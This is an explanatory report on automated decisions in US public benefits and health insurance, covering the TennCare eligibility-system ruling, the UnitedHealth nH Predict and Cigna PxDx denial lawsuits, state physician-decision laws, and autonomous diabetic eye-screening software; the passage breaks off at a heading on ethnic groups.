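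In November 2023, federal judge Waverly Crenshaw held a five-day trial in a class action on behalf of people who had lost coverage since March 2019. The *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, 2024) describes several kinds of error.

The most technical problem involved people who had once received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for poor people who are disabled or elderly. Some lose SSI when another benefit rises but remain eligible for Medicaid under special categories, each with its own way of counting income. For several months, TEDS did not reliably load the data that identified these people. Until 2020, staff were supposed to look for the data elsewhere, but they did not always do so.

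Michael Hill belonged in a category for adults disabled since childhood. TEDS put him in a different one, counted too much of his income and marked him as no longer eligible. His sister appealed in May 2019, and lawyers sent TennCare the correct category in June. TennCare ended his coverage while the appeal was pending, restored it when the lawyers complained, and did not correct his category until April 2020.

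DiJuana Davis lost her coverage because of a mistake made when TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, moved its records to a new eligibility system, TEDS. Her family and another had the same case number in an old system, so TennCare merged the two families' records and sent her letters to the wrong address. When she did not reply, TEDS ended coverage for her and her five children. She found out three days later when she phoned, and could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved. TennCare had no way to identify other families it had mixed up, and relied on them to appeal or reapply.

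People made serious mistakes too. In 2023 an employee who didn't see a marker in its usual place on the screen, and did not look elsewhere, mistakenly warned one man that his coverage would end. That August a worker wrongly ended the coverage of Curtis Amos, who is paralysed and needs 11 hours of nursing a day, without sending any notice. His lawyers noticed when they checked his online account. Requiring a person to take the final step would not have helped Amos, because a worker had taken that step in his case.

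### The 2024 findings

On 26 August 2024, Crenshaw ruled at least partly for the plaintiffs on 10 of the 15 questions before the court.

| What TennCare did | What the court found |
|---|---|
| Programming errors and design defects kept TEDS from considering every type of coverage | TennCare failed to consider all categories, and violated the Americans with Disabilities Act because the missing ones included categories for disabled people |
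| Its letters said it had looked at "different kinds of coverage" | The letters were misleading |
| As the legal basis for ending coverage, it cited 95 pages of rules | This violated the Medicaid Act and due process |
| It did not mention that people could send late paperwork within 90 days, or be excused for a good reason | This violated due process |
| It refused a hearing unless it thought the person had raised a "valid factual dispute" | This violated the Medicaid Act and due process |
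| It refused exceptions or hearings to people whose reason was that they had never received a letter | This violated due process |

More than 179,000 people received a letter from TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, with a legal citation that covered 95 pages. Kimberly Hagan, who oversaw eligibility, admitted that federal law required a specific citation. TennCare had put off switching to specific citations for more than three years because it considered other work on the system more urgent.

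Carlissa Caudill's case shows why the hearing rule mattered. She had advanced lung disease and received SSI, which automatically entitled her to TennCare, but TEDS missed her SSI payments. The questionnaire TennCare sent her did not ask about SSI. When she appealed, TennCare asked her to identify its mistake, and closed the appeal because she had not given it the facts it wanted. She had no way of knowing about the TEDS error. She then went two months without coverage and avoided treatment her doctor had advised.

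The court held TennCare responsible for the errors of both its software, TEDS, and individual workers, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*. It said TennCare could have asked for the information that TEDS did not reliably recognise. US federal law requires each state to name a single agency to answer for its Medicaid programme. This is simpler for claimants than the position in England, where several organisations each ran part of the breast screening programme.

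The plaintiffs have not yet won a remedy, and Crenshaw sent the two sides to mediation. Three weeks later, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) confirmed that the ruling was not a final judgment, so the time to appeal had not started to run. The plaintiffs' lawyers still describe the case as ongoing in the Tennessee Justice Center's *Litigation*, and no order on remedies or appeal appears to have followed. If mediation fails, the court will have to decide what TennCare must do and whether the state can afford it.

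### What due process requires

The three cases are fairly consistent on what the US Constitution requires when software cuts someone's benefits. The state must explain its reasons in enough detail for the person to answer them, and offer a real chance to contest the decision before an official who can consider the facts. None of the rulings required a human to make or approve the first decision.

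Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts decide how much protection is due by weighing three things: how much the person stands to lose; how likely the present procedure is to make a mistake, and how far another safeguard would help; and what that safeguard would cost the government. A claimant could use this test to argue for human review before a cut. The loss of nursing care is severe, and a state would have to review only the cases where the software proposed a cut. But the government could answer that an official looking at the same screen would often miss the same error, as the employee in Tennessee did in 2023. Idaho's 62% would be better evidence for the claimant, because those reviewers changed the results.

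Medicaid's system of review on request is also stronger than Israel's was. People who appealed against a quarantine text had to stay at home in the meantime, whereas people who appeal promptly against a Medicaid cut should keep their benefits until the hearing, so that human review comes before the harm. This doesn't help people who miss the deadline for keeping their coverage during an appeal, which is 20 days in Tennessee. It also doesn't help someone like Davis, whose letter went to another address, or the three Arkansas plaintiffs, whose care stopped despite their requests.

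The duty to give reasons may affect a state's choice of software more than any rule about human reviewers would. Idaho could not explain a person's budget while keeping its formula secret, and it eventually agreed to let the public inspect the formula. A state that used a machine-learning model to set care hours would find its decisions harder to explain. It would have to say what in the person's condition had changed the result, and a general description of the model would probably not be enough.

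### Why the plaintiffs seldom get money

Because states are largely immune from damages in federal court, plaintiffs usually ask for an order about future conduct instead. In *Elder*, the officials argued that even such an order was unavailable because they had restored everyone's care. The Eighth Circuit disagreed, since the state reassessed people every year with the same tools and could take their care away again.

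Lawyers shape their cases around these limits. The Tennessee plaintiffs asked the court to reinstate people's coverage and stop further terminations until TennCare had a reliable process, but they did not ask for damages. They also asked for a letter notifying former members that they could use a state procedure to find out whether they were owed past benefits. Such a notice is usually about as close as a federal court can get to awarding those benefits.

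Backdated coverage helps with bills but does not make up for missed care. TennCare retroactively closed the two-month gap in Caudill's insurance, but she had avoided doctors during that time. To be compensated for that, she would have needed to sue an official personally and overcome qualified immunity, or bring a negligence claim in state court, where the state has its own immunities.

Most of the money paid in these cases goes to lawyers. A federal statute lets people who win a civil rights case recover their legal fees, and in 2016 Winmill ordered Idaho to pay $400,234 for four years' work. The clients received no damages. Few of these cases would be possible without such fees, because people who qualify for Medicaid can rarely pay a lawyer, and lawyers can't take a share of damages when there are none.

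### Deloitte and the Federal Trade Commission

Deloitte built TEDS and still maintains it, but it was not a defendant in the Tennessee case. The constitutional duty to give notice and a hearing and the Medicaid Act's requirements both fall on the state. Deloitte could also credibly argue that it was not solely to blame, because Hagan had the final say over the system's design and still approves changes to it. TennCare could try to recover its losses under its contract with Deloitte, but people who lost coverage could not use that contract to recover theirs.

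The National Health Law Program, which also represents the Tennessee plaintiffs, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission about Deloitte's software in Texas. The Commission can act against businesses for unfair or deceptive practices, so it could investigate Deloitte directly. Hoffmann, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, notes that 20 other states used the software, and the Commission could examine its use there too. A lawsuit against TennCare cannot change what happens in those states, even if their systems share a defect.

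Deloitte could answer the complaint by arguing that an error in one state came from that state's instructions, since each state sets some of its own rules and decides what to ask of its contractor. The Commission would need to trace the error to the product or to something Deloitte had said about it. The Commission has not acted on the complaint, so nobody has tested either side's case.

### Work requirements from 2027

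States will soon have to automate a much larger set of checks. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the federal budget law of July 2025, will require many adults aged 19 to 64 to show that they work, volunteer or train for at least 80 hours a month, or study at least half-time. The requirement covers adults who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid, but exempts some groups, such as people who are medically frail. States must begin applying it by January 2027 unless they get an extension.

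The law requires states to use information they can already obtain, such as payroll data, before they ask people for proof. This should spare many workers the paperwork, but it makes coverage depend on how well software matches records from different sources. If the records do not show that someone complied or is exempt, the state must give them 30 days to prove it, then offer written notice and a hearing before it ends their coverage. Courts enforced these protections in Arkansas, Idaho and Tennessee. The statute does not also require an employee to review the case before the first letter goes out.

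A payroll database will not show that someone is too ill to work, so exemptions are likely to be the difficult part, as the special disability categories were for TEDS. People who receive and understand the letter will have a month to correct the record, but someone in Davis's position would again find out only after losing coverage.

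## nH Predict and US laws requiring a clinician to deny care

Medicare is US public health insurance for older people and some disabled people. Under Medicare Advantage, members get these benefits through a private insurer that contracts with CMS. CMS pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer generally makes more money when it covers less care.

The main lawsuit over software in these plans concerns post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that people receive after a hospital stay. Insurers decide whether to cover this care before it starts or while it is under way, so a refusal can end care that someone is already receiving, unless the patient pays for it. The members suing UnitedHealth, a private insurer, are relying mainly on the wording of their insurance contract, whereas the Medicaid recipients in Arkansas, Idaho and Tennessee could rely on due process because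 a state had cut their benefits.

### What nH Predict does, according to each side

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for insurers. It started working for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it in May 2020. Unlike the programs in Arkansas and Tennessee, nH Predict bases its estimates on the records of earlier patients, about six million of them according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. The plaintiffs call it AI, while UnitedHealth calls it a "data-driven care support tool".

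Both sides agree that nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care they will need. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool's outputs for a stay in a skilled nursing facility include the expected length of stay, the likely improvement in the patient's abilities, the intensity of therapy, the risk of returning to hospital and the help the patient will need after discharge.

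The dispute is over how the estimates are used. UnitedHealth says naviHealth's care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, use them to plan for discharge. Coordinators can approve care but cannot refuse it. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to a medical director, a physician who reviews the patient's records under Medicare's criteria and, according to UnitedHealth, does not rely on nH Predict. The company employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

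The plaintiffs say the estimate in effect became the decision. They allege that UnitedHealth threatened to fire staff who didn't follow the tool's "rigid criteria", whatever the patient's doctor recommended. Potter, citing the health news outlet STAT, says naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. The target would have left almost no room for judgment if it applied to each patient, but would have left more if it applied to an average across many patients.

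UnitedHealth's own account implies that nH Predict has some influence over coverage. Coordinators use the tool to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although UnitedHealth says the schedule ultimately depends on their clinical judgment. If the tool estimates a short stay, the review that leads to a refusal could therefore happen sooner, even if the physician who refuses coverage never sees the estimate. The court may have to decide whether this influence is compatible with a promise that people make the decisions.

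### The complaint and the appeals process

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter reports that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family then paid for almost a year of care, until he died. UnitedHealth admits that it did not cover the later services, but denies that nH Predict made the decision.

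The estates of Lokken and another member, Dale Tetzloff, sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleged that UnitedHealth was overriding doctors with a model it knew to have "a 90% error rate". More plaintiffs joined in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict since November 2019.

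UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because none of the plaintiffs had finished Medicare's appeals process. Normally, nobody can sue over Medicare benefits before completing all four levels of appeal. A member first appeals to an independent quality organisation, then asks the same organisation to reconsider, then goes to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council.

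The judge, John Tunheim, excused the plaintiffs from this requirement. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that he had to assume their allegations were true at this stage of the case. They alleged that when a patient won an appeal, UnitedHealth promptly issued another denial, and that before a final ruling, it paid the few claims that reached the last stages of appeal. If so, almost no patient could complete the process. Tunheim also found that the wait could cause irreparable harm, because patients had to pay for their care or go without it during an appeal.

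UnitedHealth also argued that the plaintiffs should have sued the federal health secretary instead. Tunheim rejected that argument because a private company that runs a Medicare Advantage plan can be sued for its own conduct.

### How a promise of human decisions became the ground of liability

The plaintiffs brought seven claims under state law, and Tunheim dismissed five of them in February 2025. Federal standards for Medicare Advantage preempt, or override, state law on the same subject. Since Congress broadened the rule in 2003, this applies even when the state law doesn't conflict with the federal standards.

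The dismissed claims included insurance bad faith, unjust enrichment and violations of consumer and insurance statutes in Oregon, Minnesota and California. The court would have had to decide what care UnitedHealth should have covered, or whether using nH Predict was a reasonable way to decide coverage, and federal regulations already govern both questions.

Two claims survived: breach of contract and breach of the implied duty to perform a contract in good faith. UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. The documents did not mention AI. Tunheim held that he could compare what the company had promised with what it did, without applying Medicare's rules. If software made the decisions, UnitedHealth may have broken its contract.

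This means the plaintiffs don't have to prove that nH Predict is inaccurate. The insurer would breach the contract if it replaced the promised staff with the model, however accurate the model was. It would not breach the contract if staff used even an inaccurate model only to plan discharges and physicians made their own decisions. The Idaho court, by contrast, examined the data and calculations behind the state's budget formula because the plaintiffs there claimed that the formula produced arbitrary results.

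UnitedHealth Group (2025) asked Tunheim to reconsider, arguing that the wording about staff and physicians follows a Medicare regulation. It said that enforcing the wording would therefore mean enforcing the regulation, so federal law should displace the contract claims too. This is a serious argument because a regulation does require professional review of refusals. But if the argument succeeded, an insurer could write a federal duty into its contract and collect premiums on that basis, and its members could not sue if it broke the promise. Tunheim refused to reconsider in June 2025 and clarified that the claims covered only breaches of the plan's own terms.

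The contract may still offer only narrow protection, because it has no rule on how long a physician must spend on a case or whether the physician may adopt a software estimate. UnitedHealth could argue that a medical director who signs a refusal has made the decision, however much the estimate influenced it. An insurer could also reword future plans to say that software helps its staff decide. This would weaken a similar contract claim, although the federal rules would still apply.

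### The order of 9 March 2026

The two sides then disputed which internal documents UnitedHealth had to hand over. Shannon Elkins, the magistrate judge handling the pre-trial stages, ruled on seven groups of requests in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). She granted some, refused others and narrowed several.

| Subject | What UnitedHealth had to produce | What the judge refused |
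|---|---|---|
| Design of nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether its makers meant it to supplant physicians; the names of the people who developed it | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Oversight | Documents from the company's AI Review Board about nH Predict, and the board members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms or AI tools |
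| Staff incentives | Records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of post-acute care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Policies | Policies and training on claims for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where naviHealth does not use the tool |

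The order was broad, but Elkins accepted several of UnitedHealth's limits. The plaintiffs can see documents that describe how nH Predict works, but they cannot inspect the program itself or the patient data behind it. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives a different impression. It says that the court rejected UnitedHealth's attempts to narrow the requests, and that the case suggests the "inner workings" of such tools may be open to disclosure.

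The refusal makes sense for a contract claim. Source code would help an expert test whether the estimates were accurate, but it would not show whether a physician felt free to ignore them. Staff targets, disciplinary records and emails about the tool's purpose are better evidence of that. Elkins also ordered UnitedHealth to name the coordinators and medical directors who took part in decisions to end coverage for 300 potential class members. The plaintiffs can ask these people how they reviewed cases.

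UnitedHealth wanted to exclude documents from before July 2019, when it began using the tool for these plans. Elkins disagreed, because earlier records could show what changed. She cited a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase can't be attributed to the software alone, because naviHealth's own staff began reviewing claims at the same time.

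### Class certification and the filed-rate defence

The court has not yet decided whether UnitedHealth breached its contracts or whether the plaintiffs can represent a class. In May 2026, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class certification and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September Elkins gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps, according to a court entry (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

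The plaintiffs will probably argue that all the members had similar contracts and were subject to the same tool. UnitedHealth says each claim depends on the patient's own circumstances. If the court has to examine every patient's medical records to find out who was entitled to more care, a class action becomes much harder to run.

Under one of the plaintiffs' theories of damages, the court would not have to decide whether any particular patient needed another week of rehabilitation. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they say that members paid for a plan in which clinicians would review claims and received a less valuable one, so each member's loss would be the amount they overpaid. This theory also fits the contract claim well, because a patient whose care a physician would have refused anyway may have lost only the human decision they had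 paid for.

UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which bars common-law challenges to prices that a regulator has approved. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) explains that a Medicare Advantage plan sends CMS a bid each year with its expected monthly cost per member. CMS compares the bid with a local benchmark and approves or rejects it. UnitedHealth argues that a court would second-guess those approved rates if it found that members had overpaid. It also says that many members pay no premium, which would make it harder to show that they overpaid.

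The plaintiffs objected that this defence came more than a year too late. They also cited an earlier ruling by the same court that the doctrine did not protect a practice the company had not disclosed to the regulator. Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence but did not decide whether it is correct. It became number 23 in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). If it succeeds, the plaintiffs could still seek compensation for the care they paid for or lost, but would have more trouble proving those losses for a whole class.

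### The alleged 90% error rate

The lawsuit alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, and bases on this the most widely repeated claim about nH Predict, that it is wrong 90% of the time. But the reversal rate covers only denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't measure the share of all denials that were wrong.

As with the reviews of Idaho's care budgets, the appealed cases were probably not typical of the rest. Far fewer people appeal here; the plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of members appeal a denial.

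The overall error rate can be written as:

error rate = (share appealed × share of appeals that succeed) + (share not appealed × share of those that were wrong)

On the plaintiffs' numbers, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals, of which 1.8 would succeed on average. Nobody knows how many of the other 998 denials were wrong. Even if every appeal were decided correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

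The 0.2% figure is also questionable. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, traces it to KFF, a health policy research organisation, whose analysis of 2021 denials covered insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage. Potter's figures for Medicare Advantage are from 2023, when insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment). Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. The table compares both sets of figures, using 80% as the success rate for Medicare Advantage appeals.

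| If this share of unappealed denials was wrong | Overall error rate with 0.2% appealed and 90% reversed | Overall error rate with 12% appealed and 80% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 10.2% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 53.6% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 88.8% |

The 2023 figures are worrying even on the most favourable assumption, because they imply that insurers reversed or lost at least 307,000 denials in a year. But the figures cover all Medicare Advantage insurers and many kinds of care, and most of those decisions had nothing to do with nH Predict. UnitedHealth similarly objects that the plaintiffs' numbers appear to describe the whole market, and denies that they are true of its own prior authorisation denials.

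A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong, since a doctor may have sent in records the insurer had not seen. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth pays claims in late-stage appeals to avoid a final ruling. If it does, some reversals reflect legal tactics rather than the merits of the case. None of these figures measures how closely nH Predict's estimates match the care that patients turn out to need. To find that out, someone would have to review a random sample of its predictions, including those for patients whose care UnitedHealth approved.

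### Cigna's PxDx and denials in batches

UnitedHealth says that a physician examines each case before a refusal. In a California lawsuit, members of Cigna's health plans allege that its doctors signed refusals without examining the cases. Cigna's system, PxDx, is a rule-based program, not AI. It compares the code for a test or procedure with the code for the patient's diagnosis, and if the two do not match Cigna's list of accepted pairs, it marks the claim for denial.

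Potter reports the allegation that doctors could use PxDx to deny claims in batches at about one a second. The complaint describes more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

On these figures, all the reviews together took about two and a half weeks of one doctor's working time. No one could read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctor's signature would have been a formality.

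Cigna says PxDx speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests and applies after patients have received them. A wrong refusal therefore leaves the patient with a bill but does not stop treatment, as it can in a nursing facility. Cigna could also argue that a doctor doesn't need to study each file when the codes plainly fail to match a rule that doctors wrote. But a code may not show why a particular patient needed the test.

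In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. As in *Lokken*, the plan's wording mattered because it said a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that signing batches of denials did not fit that description. Potter described Cigna as still fighting the case in September 2026.

Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a class action in Kentucky. Barrows, Hagood and colleagues (2024) say in their *Class Action Complaint* that they are challenging Humana's process for deciding claims, "not the denial of any individual claim". The *Lokken* plaintiffs had made a similar argument, but Tunheim held that their case still arose from denials of benefits and therefore came under Medicare's appeal rules, though he excused the plaintiffs from them.

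### The federal rules for Medicare Advantage

If a Medicare Advantage plan expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary, section 422.566 of the federal Medicare regulations already requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review the case before the plan issues its decision. The reviewer must have expertise in the kind of care at issue. Approvals do not need this review.

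Section 422.101 requires the plan to consider the person's medical history, their physician's recommendations and their clinical notes when making the decision. CMS strengthened these rules in 2023, effective 2024, and issued guidance on algorithms in February 2024. Under that guidance, a plan may use software to predict how long someone will need post-acute care, but it may not end their care based on the prediction alone and must first reassess their condition.

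The regulations permit UnitedHealth's process as the company describes it, but not as the plaintiffs describe it. They do not set a minimum time for a review or require the reviewer to work without seeing the software's estimate, so an inspector would need evidence of how staff actually used the estimate.

CMS enforces the rules through audits, and can fine a plan or stop it from enrolling new members. Patients can appeal a refusal of their own care, but they generally can't sue an insurer for breaking the regulations. In *Lokken*, Tunheim dismissed most of the state-law claims because of the detailed federal standards, so the patients lost several ways of suing without gaining a federal one.

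### California's SB 1120 and other state laws

States regulate most insurance that people buy for themselves or get through an insured employer plan. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It lets insurers use AI or other software to review claims, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so.

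The Act also requires the professional to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signed batches of refusals without opening the files would not comply. The software must not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, so a tool that only compared a patient with similar ones might break this rule. California's Department of Managed Health Care and Department of Insurance enforce these rules, and can inspect the tools and penalise insurers.

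Other states have passed similar laws, but they differ in how much influence they allow software to have.

| State law | In force | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | No automated system may make an adverse decision "wholly or partly" | Department of Insurance, which may audit insurers' systems |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | AI may not replace the health professional's role, or deny, delay or change care | Insurance Administration |
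| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary | Department of Insurance |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each such refusal and use independent judgment | Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions |

Nebraska's wording is probably the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer can say it based a refusal on both the software and a doctor's agreement with it. Arizona's is stricter, because the doctor may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Texas's could be stricter still, because if "partly" includes a recommendation that a doctor follows, insurers could not lawfully use many decision-support systems to refuse care, although they may still use software for administrative work.

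None of these laws covers every patient. Federal standards are likely to displace them in Medicare Advantage, for the reasons Tunheim gave. State insurance law also mostly doesn't apply to large employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves, because a federal statute governs their plans. Two patients in the same hospital could therefore have different rights to a doctor's decision, depending on who pays for their care.

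The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws in general. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them as part of its budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order itself could not repeal any of those laws. States defending their insurance rules could also cite the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which generally leaves insurance regulation to the states unless Congress specifically provides otherwise.

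### WISeR, Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has seldom required prior authorisation. Potter reports fewer than 400,000 such reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. CMS is now testing wider use of prior authorisation in the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The pilot began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to last six years. It covers selected services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery.

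Private technology companies review the requests with AI and other software. The software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. UnitedHealth describes the same arrangement, in which humans review only the adverse decisions.

CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avoid, adjusted for measures of quality such as speed and accuracy. A company can therefore earn more if its clinicians agree with more of the software's proposed refusals, until the quality adjustment or a CMS audit costs it more than it gains. CMS can penalise a company for improper refusals or remove it from the pilot, but the clinician who is supposed to check the software still works for a business with a financial interest in the result. A hospital's doctors may have the opposite interest, because the hospital earns money from the procedure.

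If a company refuses a request, the doctor can send more evidence and ask again as often as needed. The doctor can also provide the service anyway and submit a claim, which Medicare will probably deny. The patient or doctor can then appeal through Medicare's ordinary process, but this option helps little if the patient cannot risk having to pay for the service.

The pilot has not yet completed its first year, so there are no full-year results on refusals, appeals or patients' health. Savings alone would not show whether it works, because a company saves Medicare money whether it refuses a useless operation or a necessary one. The appeal rate would have the same flaw as the 90% figure for nH Predict. CMS could get a better answer if independent doctors reviewed a random sample of refusals, including those nobody challenged.

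## Eye screening with no human reader, and the liability of software makers

California and Texas let software approve care but require a person to refuse it. Screening for diabetic eye disease often does the reverse. In Scotland and some US clinics, software can decide that a patient's eyes are healthy enough to wait a year or more for the next test, without a clinician looking at the photographs. A person takes over only if the software finds signs of disease or cannot read the image.

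Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina. It is a leading cause of blindness among people of working age, and doctors can often save a patient's sight if they find the damage early. At a screening visit, staff photograph both retinas. Trained graders then look for tiny bulges and bleeds in the vessels, abnormal new vessels, and damage to the macula, the central area that gives sharp vision. Patients with mild changes only need another test later. More serious retinopathy, or any damage to the macula, is "referable", meaning the patient may need to see a specialist.

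### The 2018 US authorisation

On 11 April 2018 the FDA allowed the sale of IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI device for detecting a medical condition. According to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018), no specialist had to review the results, so a primary care practice could run the test. Staff upload photographs of the patient's eyes and get a result within minutes. According to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*, the doctor gets an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the screening in a year.

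The FDA reviewed a trial of 900 patients in primary care offices. The Hospitalist reports that IDx-DR correctly classified 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those who did not. If a clinic tested 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had the condition, the software would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 95 people who did not have it. About 1.5% of the patients it cleared would have the condition. Many Americans with diabetes skip their yearly visit to an eye specialist, so some patients would otherwise not have been tested.

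The FDA (2018) authorised IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one camera, the Topcon NW400. It also warned that the device does not detect other eye diseases. A patient who screens negative could still have glaucoma, which a specialist might have noticed.

The device is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker Digital Diagnostics. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the first use of autonomous AI for which CMS set a national payment. Michael Abramoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, co-wrote the paper.

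### Scotland's autograder

Scotland has let software clear images for longer. The World Health Organization case study *Scotland, United Kingdom* says that the national programme introduced an "autograder" in 2012. It reads every patient's images first and picks out the roughly 40% of patients at lowest risk. No human looks at their images, and the programme invites them back in one or two years. People grade everyone else's images.

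The autograder is largely rule-based. It checks whether an image is good enough to read and looks for two early signs of disease, microaneurysms (small bulges in the vessels) and dot haemorrhages. Its task is easier than IDx-DR's because it only has to separate eyes with no visible disease from the rest and can leave a person to judge severity.

Before the software was used nationally, Scotland's screening organisation asked for an audit in ordinary patients. Researchers ran the software on 78,601 images that people had already graded, from 33,535 consecutive patients. The American Academy of Ophthalmology reports that the software performed as well as it had in an earlier study.

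### A comparison of eight products

England's programme has relied on people to grade more than 12 million images a year. The best evidence on whether software could do part of this work comes from *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight commercial products on the same 1.2 million images. The images came from 126,365 people and covered every screening visit in North East London in 2021 and 2022. No maker had trained its product on these images or could see the human grades. The study compared each product's answer with the final grade, which came from up to three human graders.

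The first four columns of figures show the share of referable disease that each product detected. The last column shows the share of all visits that a person would still have to grade.

| Product | All patients | White | Black | South Asian | Visits left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 64.9% |
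| OphtAI | 89.8% | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 32.7% |

MONA would have saved a health service the most work, but it would have missed about 3,900 of the 24,479 visits with referable disease. NEC would have missed about 320, but it would have left people with more than three times as many visits to grade as MONA. EyeArt looks better than either for most purposes. MONA and Retmarker fall short of the 85% sensitivity that the English programme expects of its human graders.

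Most of the missed disease was at the milder end. For proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stage, the products detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight did as well as or better than the first human graders, who correctly called 95.8% of these cases referable. But the products had an easier test, because they only had to flag any sign of disease. The first graders noticed some retinopathy in 98.4% of the same cases, and only three products did better. The comparison also favours the humans somewhat, because only one in ten of the images they passed as healthy was checked again, so some of their misses were never found.

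Few of the missed cases would have been urgent. In about 18,900 visits by patients who had referable disease but still saw well, each product missed between 5 and 24 cases that needed an urgent referral.

Only eight of the 25 invited makers took part, and some of the others may have feared poor results. The largest independent comparison thus leaves out both IDx-DR, the first autonomous system in the US, and the software that Scotland uses nationally. Results from smaller studies can also mislead a buyer. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software* found that MONA detected 100% of referable retinopathy in photographs all taken by one experienced nurse, against 84.2% in London. Retinal Physician similarly warns that regulatory clearance does not ensure that a product is ready for real clinics.

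### Performance across ethnic groups

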